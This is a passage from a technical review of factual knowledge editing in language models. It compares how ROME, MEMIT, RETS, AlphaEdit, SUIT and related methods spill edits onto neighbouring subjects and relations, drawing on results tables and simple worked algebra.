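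### A different artificial world

A second synthetic study found far more damage with the same editor. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer model on 2,048 entities, each again a single token, arranged in three separate rings. The relations in each ring link each entity to its neighbours one to four places away in either direction. A counterfactual edit redirects one of these links to an entity further along the ring.

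When the new object was one place away from the old one, a single ROME edit lowered accuracy by about 2 points on a ring that the editor was supposed to protect. The loss was 67 points at two places and 75 at three or four. The edited subject is only one of 2,048 entities, so most of the lost answers must have been about other subjects.

Nishi and colleagues attribute the damage to how the model stores the rings. Its internal vectors for the entities also form a ring, and an edit that moves one entity a long way distorts the whole ring. In the world of 200 entities, each fact is arbitrary, and the model has no such pattern. The two studies also differ in model depth, number of entities and type of new object, so the cause of the different results remains uncertain.

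The ring experiments show that a ROME edit can damage a model's answers about other subjects even when no names overlap. Accuracy fell about as much for unrelated relations, so the experiments are not evidence that a shared relation carries the edit to other subjects. Some real facts, such as the months of the year, have a similar order. Nishi and colleagues made 36 MEMIT edits to the order of the months in Llama 3 8B Instruct. The further the edits moved the months, the more distorted the model's internal ring of months became. The researchers tested the model's general reasoning, but not its answers about individual months.

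### How far the result applies to natural language

The clearest natural-language counterpart uses fine-tuning instead of ROME. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen2.5-1.5B which country each of many invented places is in, then measured how much it forgot about real places. The relation was always the same, but the names varied. Some were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee", while others mixed parts of real names, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Two intermediate kinds were mixed names with one or two tokens replaced by tokens from identifiers.

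| Invented names | Cosine similarity to real cities before training | Accuracy lost after 10,000 new facts, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Mixed names, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Mixed names, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Mixed names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

With a million new facts, the loss was 39 points for mixed names but still no more than 4 for random identifiers. Even in a model trained on natural language, a shared relation did little damage by itself, which supports the result from the artificial world. The damage grew as the invented names became more similar to real ones.

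Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a model of memory like the one above. The chance of forgetting a fact falls as this quantity rises:

margin / (η√(S/d))

The margin is the original answer's lead over its closest competitor, η is the learning rate, and d is the length of the keys. S is the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old fact's key. The relation doesn't appear in the formula. The derivation is heavily simplified, so the formula predicts which facts are at greater risk, but not how many the model will forget.

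However, the new facts in this experiment had many different countries as answers, so the model couldn't learn a single new answer for the relation. In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) tested a case where it could. They trained a model with 31 million parameters on artificial facts about 120,000 subjects, then fine-tuned it on 5% of the facts for one relation, all changed to the same object. The model gave the new object for nearly all subjects, including those it hadn't seen during fine-tuning. Accuracy on the remaining facts stayed high when they changed only one fact, or ten facts from one object to another. The training data for those smaller edits included unchanged facts, whereas the data for the larger edit included none for the edited relation.

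The subjects in *Behemoth* have two-token names, so they can share a last token, which subjects with single-token names can't. The vocabulary has at most 10,000 four-digit tokens for 120,000 subjects, so on average at least 12 subjects share each last token. But Iofinova and Alistarh report accuracy over all the remaining facts, and damage to a dozen or even a few hundred subjects would barely change that average. Their result for single edits therefore doesn't show that a shared last token is harmless.

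The study by Takahashi and colleagues undermines the claim that a ROME edit spreads to other subjects simply because they share the edited relation. Meng and colleagues wrote that bleed is most likely in related neighbouring subjects, which may still be true. But the more likely reason for the small losses on CounterFact after a single ROME edit is that some neighbours have similar names or meanings, and so similar keys. The larger margins in the artificial world could also explain part of the difference from CounterFact. An experiment that used existing entities as new objects would help to settle this.

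The study tested only ROME, so it doesn't challenge the evidence that plain fine-tuning, KE and MEND spread edits through the relation. Because the subject always comes first in the artificial world, the study also can't rule out that ROME spreads edits this way when a prompt states the relation before the subject, as in "The headquarters of Gazi University is in".

### Relation similarity and object density

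Takahashi and colleagues also report that an edit is more likely to affect facts whose relations resemble the edited one. In the 6-layer model on the random graph, the average similarity to the edited relation was 0.59 for affected facts and 0.49 for unaffected ones. They report a similar link with object density, which measures how close together the model's internal vectors for different answers are, although that same model and graph showed a slight difference in the opposite direction.

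Both comparisons include only the edited subject's own facts. They suggest that an edit to the Louvre's location might affect the model's answer about which city owns the Louvre more than its answer about who designed it. They don't suggest that the edit would affect the model's answer about who owns the British Museum. The edited subject's facts all have the same key at its name, so they all receive the full change there, and which answers survive can then depend partly on the relation and object. Other subjects have different keys, and fewer than 1% of the answers about them changed, which is too few to look for the same pattern.

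## Edits keyed to the relation, and differences between kinds of relation

ROME's edits seldom spread through a shared relation, because ROME computes its key at the subject's name, often before the model has read the question. But a key that represents Lionel Messi in general can't distinguish his native language from his club. In an example from *Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a ROME edit changed Messi's native language to Chinese in GPT-2 XL, and the model then named his club as Shanghai Shenhua instead of FC Barcelona.

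When the same edit was made with their own editor, RETS, the model still answered Barcelona. RETS takes its key from the last token of the relation, such as "of" in "Lionel Messi is a native speaker of", when the model has processed both the name and the relation. But prompts about other people's native languages end in much the same way, so the edit may change those answers too.

### What the model has recalled by the end of the question

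Liu and colleagues chose this position after running a variant of causal tracing. They added noise to the words of the relation instead of the subject's name, then restored one internal output at a time. In GPT-2 XL, restoring an output at the last relation token raised the right object's probability by 2.23 percentage points, averaged over layers and 1,000 facts. At other tokens, the gain was at most 0.06 points. The pattern was similar in GPT-J, but in Llama 2 7B the gain at the last relation token was only 0.06 points.

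This is weak evidence that the model stores anything at the last relation token. That token was also the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, so restoring an output there affects the answer more directly than restoring one anywhere else.

In a second test, Liu and colleagues examined what the vector at that token contains. They applied the model's final prediction step to the vector at each layer, took the 50 highest-ranked words, and counted how many were among 200 possible answers for the relation, collected from Wikidata. In GPT-2 XL, the share rose until about layer 36 of 48 and then levelled off. For a prompt about the native language of Evan Dimas Darmono, an Indonesian footballer, the top ten words at layer 35 included English, Arabic, Hindi and Italian, but not Indonesian. The vector seems to hold answers of the right type for the question, whether or not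 they are correct for the person.

Blocking the feed-forward parts reduced this share much more than blocking attention, which is why RETS edits a feed-forward matrix. Attention may matter too, since Wei, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective*, also traced the effect of noise on relation words and found evidence of relation knowledge in both the attention and feed-forward parts.

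*SCAN* (2026) describes an editor that changes selected internal features. Some features that its search found for an edit represented language in general, not the edited fact, and were not active at any token of the subject's name. The paper warns that changing such features indiscriminately would make the edit too broad.

### Why RETS needs a subject constraint

RETS uses the same kind of formula as ROME, but in a later layer (36 in GPT-2 XL, 18 in GPT-J and 23 in Llama 2 7B). Liu and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between keys at the last relation token. It averaged 0.54 for prompts about different neighbours but only 0.39 for rewordings of a fact, perhaps partly because CounterFact puts unrelated text in front of its rewordings. An edit at this token can therefore affect a different subject more than it affects a reworded question about the edited one.

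To limit the effect on other subjects, RETS adds a subject constraint. Liu and colleagues ran the model on 20,000 CounterFact prompts with different subjects and recorded the keys at the last relation token. If Kᵣ is the matrix of these keys, the edit becomes

Ŵ = W + Λ((C + KᵣKᵣᵀ)⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

This is ROME's formula with C + KᵣKᵣᵀ in place of C, so the same substitution applies to the interference ratio. The extra term penalizes changes along directions that many questions share.

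Suppose, as an invented example, that the first number in a key reflects the relation and the second reflects the Louvre. The Louvre's key is (2, 1) and the British Museum's is (2, 0). If C is the identity matrix, the British Museum receives 4/5 = 0.8 of the change. Adding 25 prompts about other subjects, each with the key (2, 0), changes C to diag(101, 1) and lowers the British Museum's share to 0.04. The share for a reworded question about the Louvre, with the key (2, 0.5), also falls, from 0.9 to 0.52, because the edit now depends mostly on the part of the key that identifies the Louvre.

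### Errors about neighbours and errors about the edited subject

The neighbourhood score doesn't cover errors like the one about Messi's club, so Liu and colleagues added a score for the edited subject's other relations. They wrote extra prompts for people, places, organisations and products, and recorded the unedited model's top answers. The same-subject score is the share of these prompts on which the original answer stays more probable than the newly inserted object after the edit. The unedited model scores 100 by construction, whether or not its answers are true.

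The table gives results for single edits, in percent. They come from 10,000 CounterFact records for GPT-2 XL, 2,000 for GPT-J and 1,000 for Llama 2 7B, except for the MEMIT row, which comes from a separate run on 1,000 records.

| Model and editor | Efficacy | Paraphrase score | Neighbourhood score | Same-subject score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 21.0 | 24.1 | 78.6 | 100.0 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 76.0 | 41.1 |
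| MEMIT | 94.9 | 79.5 | 77.4 | 61.3 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.2 | 47.8 | 70.6 | 74.9 |
| RETS | 100.0 | 71.5 | 68.6 | 78.5 |
| RETS without the constraint | 100.0 | 67.2 | 35.1 | 86.9 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 13.7 | 15.3 | 83.7 | 100.0 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.0 | 79.4 | 48.5 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.6 | 47.4 | 80.1 | 89.1 |
| RETS | 100.0 | 74.2 | 65.5 | 83.3 |
| RETS without the constraint | 100.0 | 82.0 | 23.7 | 90.7 |
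| Llama 2 7B, unedited | 13.8 | 16.1 | 81.2 | 100.0 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 93.4 | 77.4 | 53.6 |
| RETS | 98.3 | 74.6 | 72.3 | 83.1 |

Without the constraint, an edit at the relation's last token makes GPT-J prefer the new object on 76% of neighbour prompts. Applying the same formula at the subject's name lowers the score on these prompts by only about four points.

The constraint recovers 33.5 of the 43.5 points lost on GPT-2 XL and 41.8 of the 60 points lost on GPT-J, but it lowers the same-subject score by seven or eight points. The generated text also becomes more repetitive, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the constraint. The recovery may be smaller on new subjects, because the constraint prompts come from the same dataset as the test.

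On GPT-2 XL, RETS preserves the edited subject's other facts better than ROME does, but it does more damage to neighbours. RETS loses 21.5 points on the subject's other facts and 10.0 on neighbours, while ROME loses 58.9 and 2.6. The true gap on the subject's other facts may be wider, because the same-subject score could count an answer like "Shanghai Shenhua" as a success. That answer is neither Messi's original club nor the inserted word "Chinese".

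Which method is better depends on how many facts each kind of error can affect. Suppose a model knows 30 other facts about the Louvre and the locations of 10,000 other buildings, and that the losses above apply to all of them. ROME would spoil about 18 facts about the Louvre and 260 about other buildings, while RETS would spoil about 6 and 1,000, respectively. A developer who expects mostly questions about the Louvre might still prefer RETS.

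On GPT-J, constrained fine-tuning beats RETS on both kinds of error but does poorly on rewordings, as it did in 2022. MEMIT's same-subject score is 20 points higher than ROME's, but its edits are also weaker. Part of the apparent precision may again come from making a smaller change.

Wei and colleagues tested a different task, changing the model's answer about the relation itself. They used prompts such as "The relation between Lyon and Manila is" and edited the model to answer "twin city". With ROME on GPT-2 XL, nearly all of these edits succeeded, and the neighbourhood score was 77.9, close to the unedited model's usual 78. But when the prompt asked for Lyon's twin city in the ordinary way, the new object was more probable than the original one in only 28% of cases, compared with about 22% before an edit. The neighbourhood score stayed high largely because the edit hardly affected answers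 to the ordinary question.

### Published comparisons between relations

No published table appears to give separate neighbourhood scores for places, native languages, professions, makers and employers after single edits. The closest evidence comes from the MEMIT paper, which reports tests with 300 edits for each of the 27 CounterFact relations that have at least 300 records.

For every relation, plain fine-tuning had poor specificity, and MEMIT had a better overall score than fine-tuning and MEND. All the editors had difficulty changing which sport an athlete plays. For that relation, and for which company owns a product, MEMIT also showed a trade-off between specificity and success on rewordings.

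These results can't be used to rank relations by how far one edit spreads, because each neighbour was exposed to 300 edits of its own relation, and their effects add up. The developers also don't separate a relation's effect from the unedited model's knowledge of that relation's neighbours.

Another of their experiments mixed two relations in one batch. The four pairs differed in whether the subjects and objects were of the same type:

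| Relations mixed | Subjects | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Citizenship and official language | Different | Different |
| Position in a sport and native language | Same | Different |
| Country of a place and country of origin of a product | Different | Same |
| Citizenship and place of work | Same | Same |

MEMIT's score for each mixture of two relations was close to the average of its scores for the two relations alone, in batches of up to 700 facts with ten runs per result. If edits interfered mainly with others of the same relation, a mixture should score above that average, because each edit would share its relation with only half of the batch. The result agrees with the finding from the artificial world that a shared relation has little effect by itself when the key comes from the subject's name. This evidence is indirect because the score combines success on the edits with results on rewordings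 and neighbours.

### Neurons that serve one relation

Models use some of the same parts to answer the same question about many subjects. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for these parts in Llama 2 7B and 13B, using 12 relations. For each relation, they ranked the feed-forward neurons by how well their activity separated prompts about that relation from prompts about others. They then set the outputs of the top 3,000 neurons (out of about 836,000 in the 7B model) to zero and tested 50 other facts with the same relation but different subjects.

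Switching off neurons tied to a relation lowered accuracy for most relations, whereas switching off 3,000 random neurons made little difference. An edit whose key relies on relation-specific neurons would take effect whenever a prompt asks about that relation, as happens with RETS without its constraint.

Some relations were much more sensitive to losing neurons than others. Switching off only 50 neurons reduced the model's accuracy at naming a star's constellation from 80% to 50%, and its accuracy at naming the instrument a person plays fell by a similar amount. The model still named people's occupations with about 20% accuracy after losing 50,000 neurons. Its accuracy at naming the company that makes a product fell moderately after losing 3,000. Liu and colleagues suggest that relations with fewer possible objects may depend on fewer neurons, but they didn't test this.

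Switching off the neurons for one relation also changed answers about other relations, in ways that are hard to generalise. Switching off the neurons for a person's professional sport damaged answers about playing positions, but not the other way round. Switching off those for a company's chief executive slightly improved answers about its headquarters. Many of the effects differed between the 7B and 13B models, although both learned from the same data.

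With 50 test facts per relation, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so small differences between relations mean little. Switching neurons off is also much cruder than editing a fact. The results show that a change can spread to other subjects through the relation, but not which relations an ordinary ROME or MEMIT edit would spread through most.

### How relations differ before any edit

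Even if an edit affected every neighbour equally, the neighbourhood score could fall by different amounts for different relations, depending on how far ahead the true objects were before the edit.

For example, suppose an edit changes a French speaker's native language to English and lowers the log-odds of French against English by 2 for every neighbour. These log-odds are the natural logarithm of P(French)/P(English), which equals the raw score for French minus the raw score for English.

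| Neighbour | P(French) before | P(English) before | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 90% | 2% | 3.8 | 1.8 | French stays ahead |
| Weakly known | 40% | 20% | 0.7 | −1.3 | English overtakes French |
| Already wrong | 20% | 40% | −0.7 | −2.7 | English was already ahead |

Suppose edits to two relations cause the same shift, which is enough to make the model wrong about weakly known neighbours but not well-known ones. If the first relation has nine well-known neighbours and one weakly known one, its score falls from 100% to 90%. If the second has four well-known neighbours, four weakly known ones and two that were already wrong, its score falls from 80% to 40%.

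Subtracting the unedited model's score doesn't solve the problem. If the model answers correctly about eight well-known neighbours and incorrectly about two others, the relation also starts at 80%, but this edit would leave its score unchanged. A fair comparison would report both the average shift in log-odds and the number of answers that flip.

#### Few objects and likely guesses

CounterFact takes its false objects from the same relation, so when a relation has few possible objects, the false one is more likely to be an answer the model would have given anyway. English is a plausible answer for the native language of almost anyone the model can't identify. Another record changes the position of the American footballer Percy Snow from linebacker to goaltender, and its neighbours are other linebackers. A model that identifies them as American footballers is unlikely to answer "goaltender",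 which is a position in other sports. The plausibility of the new object for the neighbours therefore matters more than the number of possible objects.

#### How well the model knows the neighbours

Larger models tend to have higher neighbourhood scores before editing. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, the unedited GPT-2 medium scored 75%, below both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Relations whose neighbours are famous should also have higher scores before editing.

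The experiments with relation neurons give some evidence that facts mentioned more often in text are harder to disrupt. Liu and colleagues counted how many documents in a large public collection of text mention both the subject and the object of a fact. Facts that survived the loss of 3,000 neurons generally appeared in more documents than facts that didn't, except for three relations in the 7B model and two in the 13B model. The difference was statistically significant only in the 13B model (p = 0.03, compared with p = 0.11 in the 7B model).

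#### Names and prompts

Names affect both the shift and the starting lead. Products from one maker often have similar names, such as the Nokia N70 and N80, so their keys may overlap. But a name that contains the maker also reveals the answer, which should give the true object a large starting lead. A French speaker's name may reveal the language without sharing any token with the names of other French speakers. It isn't obvious which effect is larger for makers or for languages.

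The prompts add noise. In the record that changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, the ten neighbour prompts cover only eight people, and three of them are about the politician François Bayrou. One of those three, "François Bayrou, a native", could continue with "of" instead of a language. A breakdown by relation therefore needs many different subjects as well as many prompts.

### Surprising answers spread further

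The plausibility of a new answer may also affect how far it spreads. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025) describes models that learned 1,320 short texts, one at a time, by gradient descent. Each text contained one of 12 keywords, three each for colours, places, jobs and foods. After learning a text that associated joy with vermilion, a PaLM 2 model also gave vermilion as a colour for sand, polluted water and human skin.

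Spread was strongest when the keyword had been surprising in the text. If the model had given the keyword a probability below about one in a thousand before training, it usually became more likely in answers to other questions on the same theme. Above that probability, there was very little spread. The same pattern held among the 110 texts for a single keyword, so it can't be due only to differences between colours, places and jobs. Spread to questions on a different theme, such as from colours to countries, was much weaker.

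Sun and colleagues also rewrote 48 of the texts that had spread most, leading up to the keyword to make it less surprising. This reduced the spread by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in both Gemma 2B and Llama 7B. Some of the reduction could be due to chance, since they had selected the worst cases, but in PaLM 2 it was larger than the reduction from ordinary rewriting.

If the same holds for fact edits, an unlikely new object has two opposing effects on measured bleed. It needs a larger shift to become more likely than the true object, but learning it may also cause a larger shift. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the new keyword sometimes replaced even answers that the model had been confident about. They couldn't explain the mechanism. They tested gradient training on whole texts, not ROME or MEMIT, and they don't rank the four themes.

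### Which relations carry a new answer to other subjects

The broadest comparison of relations, Mehri and Schütze's (2026) *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, also uses fine-tuning. It took 70 relations, including the continent of a place and the headquarters of a company, and replaced each possible answer with an arbitrary animal. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". Mehri and Schütze taught a model the animals for some places, in prompts about emblems in a novel, without explaining the rule, and then tested it on other places. If the model treats Paris and Munich as alike, learning "crab" for Paris should lead it to give "crab" for Munich.

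Munich serves as a CounterFact neighbour here because it shares both the relation and the original answer with Paris. In this experiment the edit is meant to spread to other subjects, but the same tendency would count as bleed if someone wanted to change only Paris.

The new answers spread much further for some relations than for others. Before fine-tuning, Mehri and Schütze trained a linear classifier to read the original answer from the model's vector at the last subject token. The new answers spread further for relations where this classifier was more accurate. Across relations, the correlation between accuracy and spread was 0.87 to 0.92 in each of 11 models with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters. It was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for the number of answers, the number of training subjects, how often the subjects appear in text and how well the model recalled the original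 facts.

Recall alone was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74. A model can therefore recall two relations equally well but apply a new answer from one subject to another more readily for one relation than for the other. The numbers of objects and training subjects don't explain this difference either.

This suggests a reason why edits might affect other subjects more for some relations than for others, but it is untested for single edits. Mehri and Schütze trained all of a model's weights for 20 passes over at least 25 subjects per relation, with at least four subjects for each answer, whereas a ROME edit changes one matrix for one subject. Researchers could test whether the pattern holds for single edits by running the same classifier on CounterFact's relations and comparing its accuracy with the average shift in log-odds among each relation's neighbours.

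## Holding other subjects fixed during an edit

One CounterFact record changes the maker of the iPad from Apple to Honda. The edited model should still name Apple as the maker of the iPhone 11, but the edit can change that answer too. Baghel, Jordan and colleagues (2025) call this OverEdit in *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing*. To reduce it, they include one neighbouring fact, such as the maker of the iPhone 11, in the search for the new value. They took the idea from work on fine-tuning, where training on neighbouring facts alongside the new one protected them better than conventional editing did.

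### Adding a neighbour to the loss

For the iPad, MEMIT searches for a vector δ to add to the model's internal vector at the last subject token. Neighbour-assisted editing adds one term to the loss that this search minimises:

loss = −mean log P(Honda | iPad, δ) + KL − log P(Apple | iPhone 11, δ)

The first two terms are the ordinary loss. The mean is over copies of the iPad prompt with different random text in front, and KL is the same kind of penalty as in ROME's search. The last term, which is new, is small only if the model still answers "Apple" after the same δ is added to its vector for the iPhone 11. The search therefore treats the neighbour as if it received the whole change, an interference ratio of 1. The formula for writing the result into the weights stays the same.

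In an invented example, Apple leads Honda by 4 points in raw score for the iPad and by 9 for the iPhone 11. A δ that shifts both by 12 points towards Honda changes both answers, while a 7-point shift changes only the iPad answer, putting Honda 3 points ahead for the iPad and leaving Apple 2 ahead for the iPhone. The new term favours the smaller shift, but a smaller shift may also fail on more rewordings. The search might instead find a δ that works only in combination with the iPad's own vector. Baghel and colleagues didn't test which of these happens.

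They tested the method with MEMIT and with PMET, a variant that optimises the attention and feed-forward outputs separately but uses only the feed-forward part to change the weights. One pass often left edits incomplete, so they repeated the procedure up to ten times, until the edited weights worked about as well as the vectors they were meant to reproduce. They left out ROME, and MEMIT on Llama 2, because repeated editing with these methods made the models collapse.

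The table shows the percentage of prompts about neighbours where the model's top answer was still the true object, and the percentage of reworded prompts where it was the new object.

| Model and editor | Neighbours, ordinary loss | Neighbours, with the new term | Rewordings, ordinary loss | Rewordings, with the new term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 52 | 86 | 38 | 36 |
| GPT-2 XL, PMET | 67 | 85 | 31 | 29 |
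| GPT-J, MEMIT | 63 | 81 | 79 | 75 |
| GPT-J, PMET | 65 | 80 | 72 | 69 |
| Llama 2 7B, PMET | 70 | 26 | 72 | 47 |

On the two GPT models, the new term protected many more neighbours and lowered the score on rewordings by only two to four points. The neighbourhood score also improved, from 77 to 95 for MEMIT on GPT-2 XL.

The neighbour term lowers edit success more when the edits are not repeated. After a single pass with MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, the new object was the top answer for 87% of edits without the term and 78% with it. On GPT-J, the term reduced success on rewordings from 71% to 63%.

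Repeating the edit damaged Llama 2. After one pass, the model kept 76% of its answers about neighbours with the new term and 71% without it. But the edits never met the stopping rule, and by the tenth pass the model had lost most of these answers and many of the edits. PMET with the ordinary loss stayed stable on the same model, so the neighbour term must have contributed to the damage.

### Does protecting one neighbour protect others?

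Baghel and colleagues kept only records with at least two neighbours that the model answered correctly, which left 739 records for GPT-2 XL, 960 for GPT-J and 1,340 for Llama 2. For each record, they included one neighbour in the loss and used the rest to calculate the neighbour scores in the table. Protecting one neighbour therefore also protects others, at least on the GPT models.

Some of this protection may come from other edits in the same batch. CounterFact records can share neighbours, so a test neighbour for the iPad record could be the protected neighbour in another Apple product's record. Baghel and colleagues describe keeping test and protected neighbours separate within a record, but not across a batch. Editing one fact at a time would rule out this explanation.

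The test neighbours also have the same original object as the protected one. If δ leaves "Apple" in place for the iPhone 11, it will probably do so for a MacBook, but the result doesn't show whether answers about a Nokia phone are preserved. The new term could even make those answers worse, because it rewards a high probability of "Apple" for the iPhone rather than an unchanged one, so a δ that raises the probability of "Apple" for many subjects would also satisfy it.

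### AlphaEdit: a projection away from common keys

AlphaEdit (Fang et al., 2025) limits the weight change to directions in which keys from ordinary text have almost no component, without needing a chosen set of neighbouring subjects. Fang and colleagues prove that this leaves the model's output unchanged when a prompt asks about the preserved knowledge.

AlphaEdit first collects keys from ordinary text as the columns of a matrix K₀ and computes K₀K₀ᵀ, the same kind of statistics as ROME's key covariance matrix. It then finds this matrix's eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions. Each has an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the collected keys extend along that direction. AlphaEdit keeps the eigenvectors with eigenvalues near zero as the columns of a matrix U₀. Multiplying a key by the projection P = U₀U₀ᵀ removes everything outside the kept directions.

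Finally, the editor computes a weight change of the form ΔP that minimises the error on the new facts, the effect on facts from earlier edits and the size of the change. For a collected key k₀, Pk₀ is close to zero, so ΔPk₀ is too, and the edited matrix returns nearly the same value for k₀ as before.

For a first edit of one fact, the formula simplifies. Relative to the edited subject, another subject with key k receives

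k\*ᵀPk / k\*ᵀPk\*

This is the interference ratio with P in place of C⁻¹. The next table uses the earlier two-number keys, with the edited subject at (1, 1) and C = diag(4, 1). We assume that AlphaEdit discards the common direction, so P = diag(0, 1).

| Key of the other subject | Share with the identity matrix | Share with C | Share with AlphaEdit's P |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), along the common direction | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
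| (0, 1), along the rare direction | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| (1, −1), perpendicular to the edited key | 0 | −0.6 | −1 |

The projection completely protects the common direction, but a subject along the rare direction receives the full change. The proof covers only keys that resemble the collected ones, and a neighbouring subject's key may not resemble them.

This would explain why AlphaEdit still affects neighbours, as in the 21-point loss that Suresh and Hariharan found on Llama 3 8B. Their score after editing is within about a point of the original paper's on that model, and within half a point on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, so the loss doesn't come from a faulty reproduction. They point out that AlphaEdit computes the projection only once, from a fixed sample of knowledge, and suggest that many edits may use up the available directions, which could be why the models they tested broke down at around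 5,000 edits.

### SUIT: a narrower key and value

*SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) keeps AlphaEdit's formula but changes the key and value that go into it. In one example, the edit changes Chrome's developer from Google to Apple.

They assume that Chrome's key has a part that many names share, such as being a proper noun, and a part specific to Chrome. To find the shared part, they collect the keys of 10,000 subjects from ParaRel and rank perpendicular directions by how much of the keys' total squared length each one carries. They take directions from the top of the list until these carry 40% of the total in Llama 3, or 60% in GPT-J and Qwen2.5. If the columns of U are these directions, the new key is

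k′ = k\* − UUᵀk\*

For the value, SUIT also searches for a vector to add to the model's internal vector h, but only within two directions. Direction w₁ should raise the score of "Apple", and w₂ should support "Google". The editor swaps the amounts of the two directions in h by adding

δ′ = (h·w₂ − h·w₁)(w₁ − w₂)

Gradient descent finds directions w₁ and w₂ that make "Apple" probable, with a penalty that keeps them close to perpendicular. The edit swaps the components of h along these directions. If the directions are perpendicular and h has 1 unit along w₁ and 5 along w₂, it has 5 along w₁ and 1 along w₂ after the edit. The size of the change therefore depends on the difference between the two components already in h, whereas MEMIT's search can return any vector and only penalizes large ones.

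Park and colleagues made 1,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100, using only facts the model already answered correctly. The table gives the percentage of neighbour prompts on which the edited model still produced the true object.

| Model | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 28.2 | 31.0 | 74.2 |
| GPT-J | 35.8 | 49.0 | 67.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.2 | 43.4 | 72.3 |

These scores are lower than typical neighbourhood scores because the true object must be the model's answer, not just more probable than the new one. Weaker edits don't explain SUIT's advantage, since at least 99% of its edits succeeded on every model and its scores on rewordings were no more than half a point below AlphaEdit's. When Park and colleagues edited Llama 3 one fact at a time, AlphaEdit's neighbour score fell to 16.5, while SUIT's was 71.9.

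Most of the protection comes from restricting the key. On Llama 3, restricting only the key raised the neighbour score from AlphaEdit's 31.0 to 74.7, while restricting only the value raised it to 44.6. This fits the algebra, in which the key determines how much of the change another subject receives. But restricting the key alone reduced success on rewordings from 88.7% to 77.9%. Adding the value restriction raised it to 90.3%.

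SUIT still changes many answers. Park and colleagues made 1,000 edits to Llama 3 and compared its responses to zsRE check questions before and after. The first token stayed the same for 51.9% of these questions with SUIT and 31.2% with AlphaEdit. Some of the differences may be only in wording.

#### The disturbance at a name's last token

Park and colleagues also measured what the edits do inside Llama 3. For CounterFact facts they hadn't edited, they compared the feed-forward outputs of the original and edited models at the last subject token. All three editors changed these outputs, and SUIT changed them least. In a Wikinews passage, the internal vectors generally changed more at the last tokens of names, such as "OS" in "NOS" and "ner" in "Donner", than elsewhere. The edits seem to have affected names in general, including those with no obvious link to the edited facts.

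A further measurement suggests how. Park and colleagues split each key into its shared and specific parts and calculated how large the edit's effect would be through the shared part alone. They divided the squared length of this effect by that of the full effect:

| Prompts | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edited facts | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.004 |
| Neighbours | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.02 |

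SUIT's low values are expected because it is designed to remove the shared part from the key. The values for MEMIT and AlphaEdit suggest that the edit reaches neighbours mostly through features that many names share.

AlphaEdit should avoid common directions, so its value of 0.81 is surprising. This is probably because it takes its statistics from ordinary text, where subject names are a small share of the tokens. A direction that many names share can be rare in that text, and AlphaEdit then allows edits along it. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation directly.

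### Is the key covariance matrix necessary?

In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu and colleagues argue that editing methods should replace the key covariance matrix C with the identity matrix, as RoSE does. They expect an edit to have almost no effect on other subjects even without C, because the average similarity between different subjects' keys is only 0.04 in Qwen2.5-7B. They make the same argument against AlphaEdit's projection.

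They also argue that C does harm, because C⁻¹ magnifies small differences between phrasings of the same question. When they edited several facts about one subject in Qwen2.5-7B, rephrasing the question moved the edited value by about 26.1 on average with C and 17.4 with the identity matrix. The tolerance radius was 23.3, so only the identity matrix kept the average shift within it. On Llama 3.1 8B, replacing C with the identity matrix reduced the shift from 2.6 to 2.2, still above the radius of 1.7.

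The main evidence about other facts comes from S2RKE, a benchmark in which each subject receives several edits. Locality is the percentage of correct answers about unrelated facts.

| Model and prompts | Unedited | MEMIT | MEMIT-Merge | RoSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, statements | not stated | 72.8 | 72.0 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions | 64.3 | 63.6 | 63.8 | 63.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 65.3 | 65.2 | 65.2 | 64.8 |
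| Qwen2.5-14B, instructions | 65.0 | 65.0 | 64.9 | 64.8 |

RoSE has the lowest locality in every row, but by less than a point each time. Even that difference may not come from the matrix C, because RoSE also searches for values in a different way. Its edits succeed more often too (86.7% against 75.5% for MEMIT-Merge on instructions to Qwen2.5-7B), so it may disturb other facts more because it edits more strongly. C therefore seems to add little when there are only a few edits and the questions are unrelated to them.

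#### The case for keeping it

These tests are easy for the identity matrix because the questions are about unrelated facts, whose keys should overlap least with the edited key. The batches are also small. Liu and colleagues describe four edits as typical of S2RKE, and their longest sequence has 40.

Small overlaps matter more as edits accumulate. Suppose a developer makes 1,000 separate edits, and each passes 4% of its change to the same other subject. If the changes are equally long and point in unrelated directions, the portions passed on add up to about 0.04 × √1,000, or 1.3 times one full change. If the developer makes the edits together, the total may be smaller, because a batch formula can allow for overlaps among the edited keys. But in either case, an average similarity of 0.04 doesn't show that other subjects are safe.

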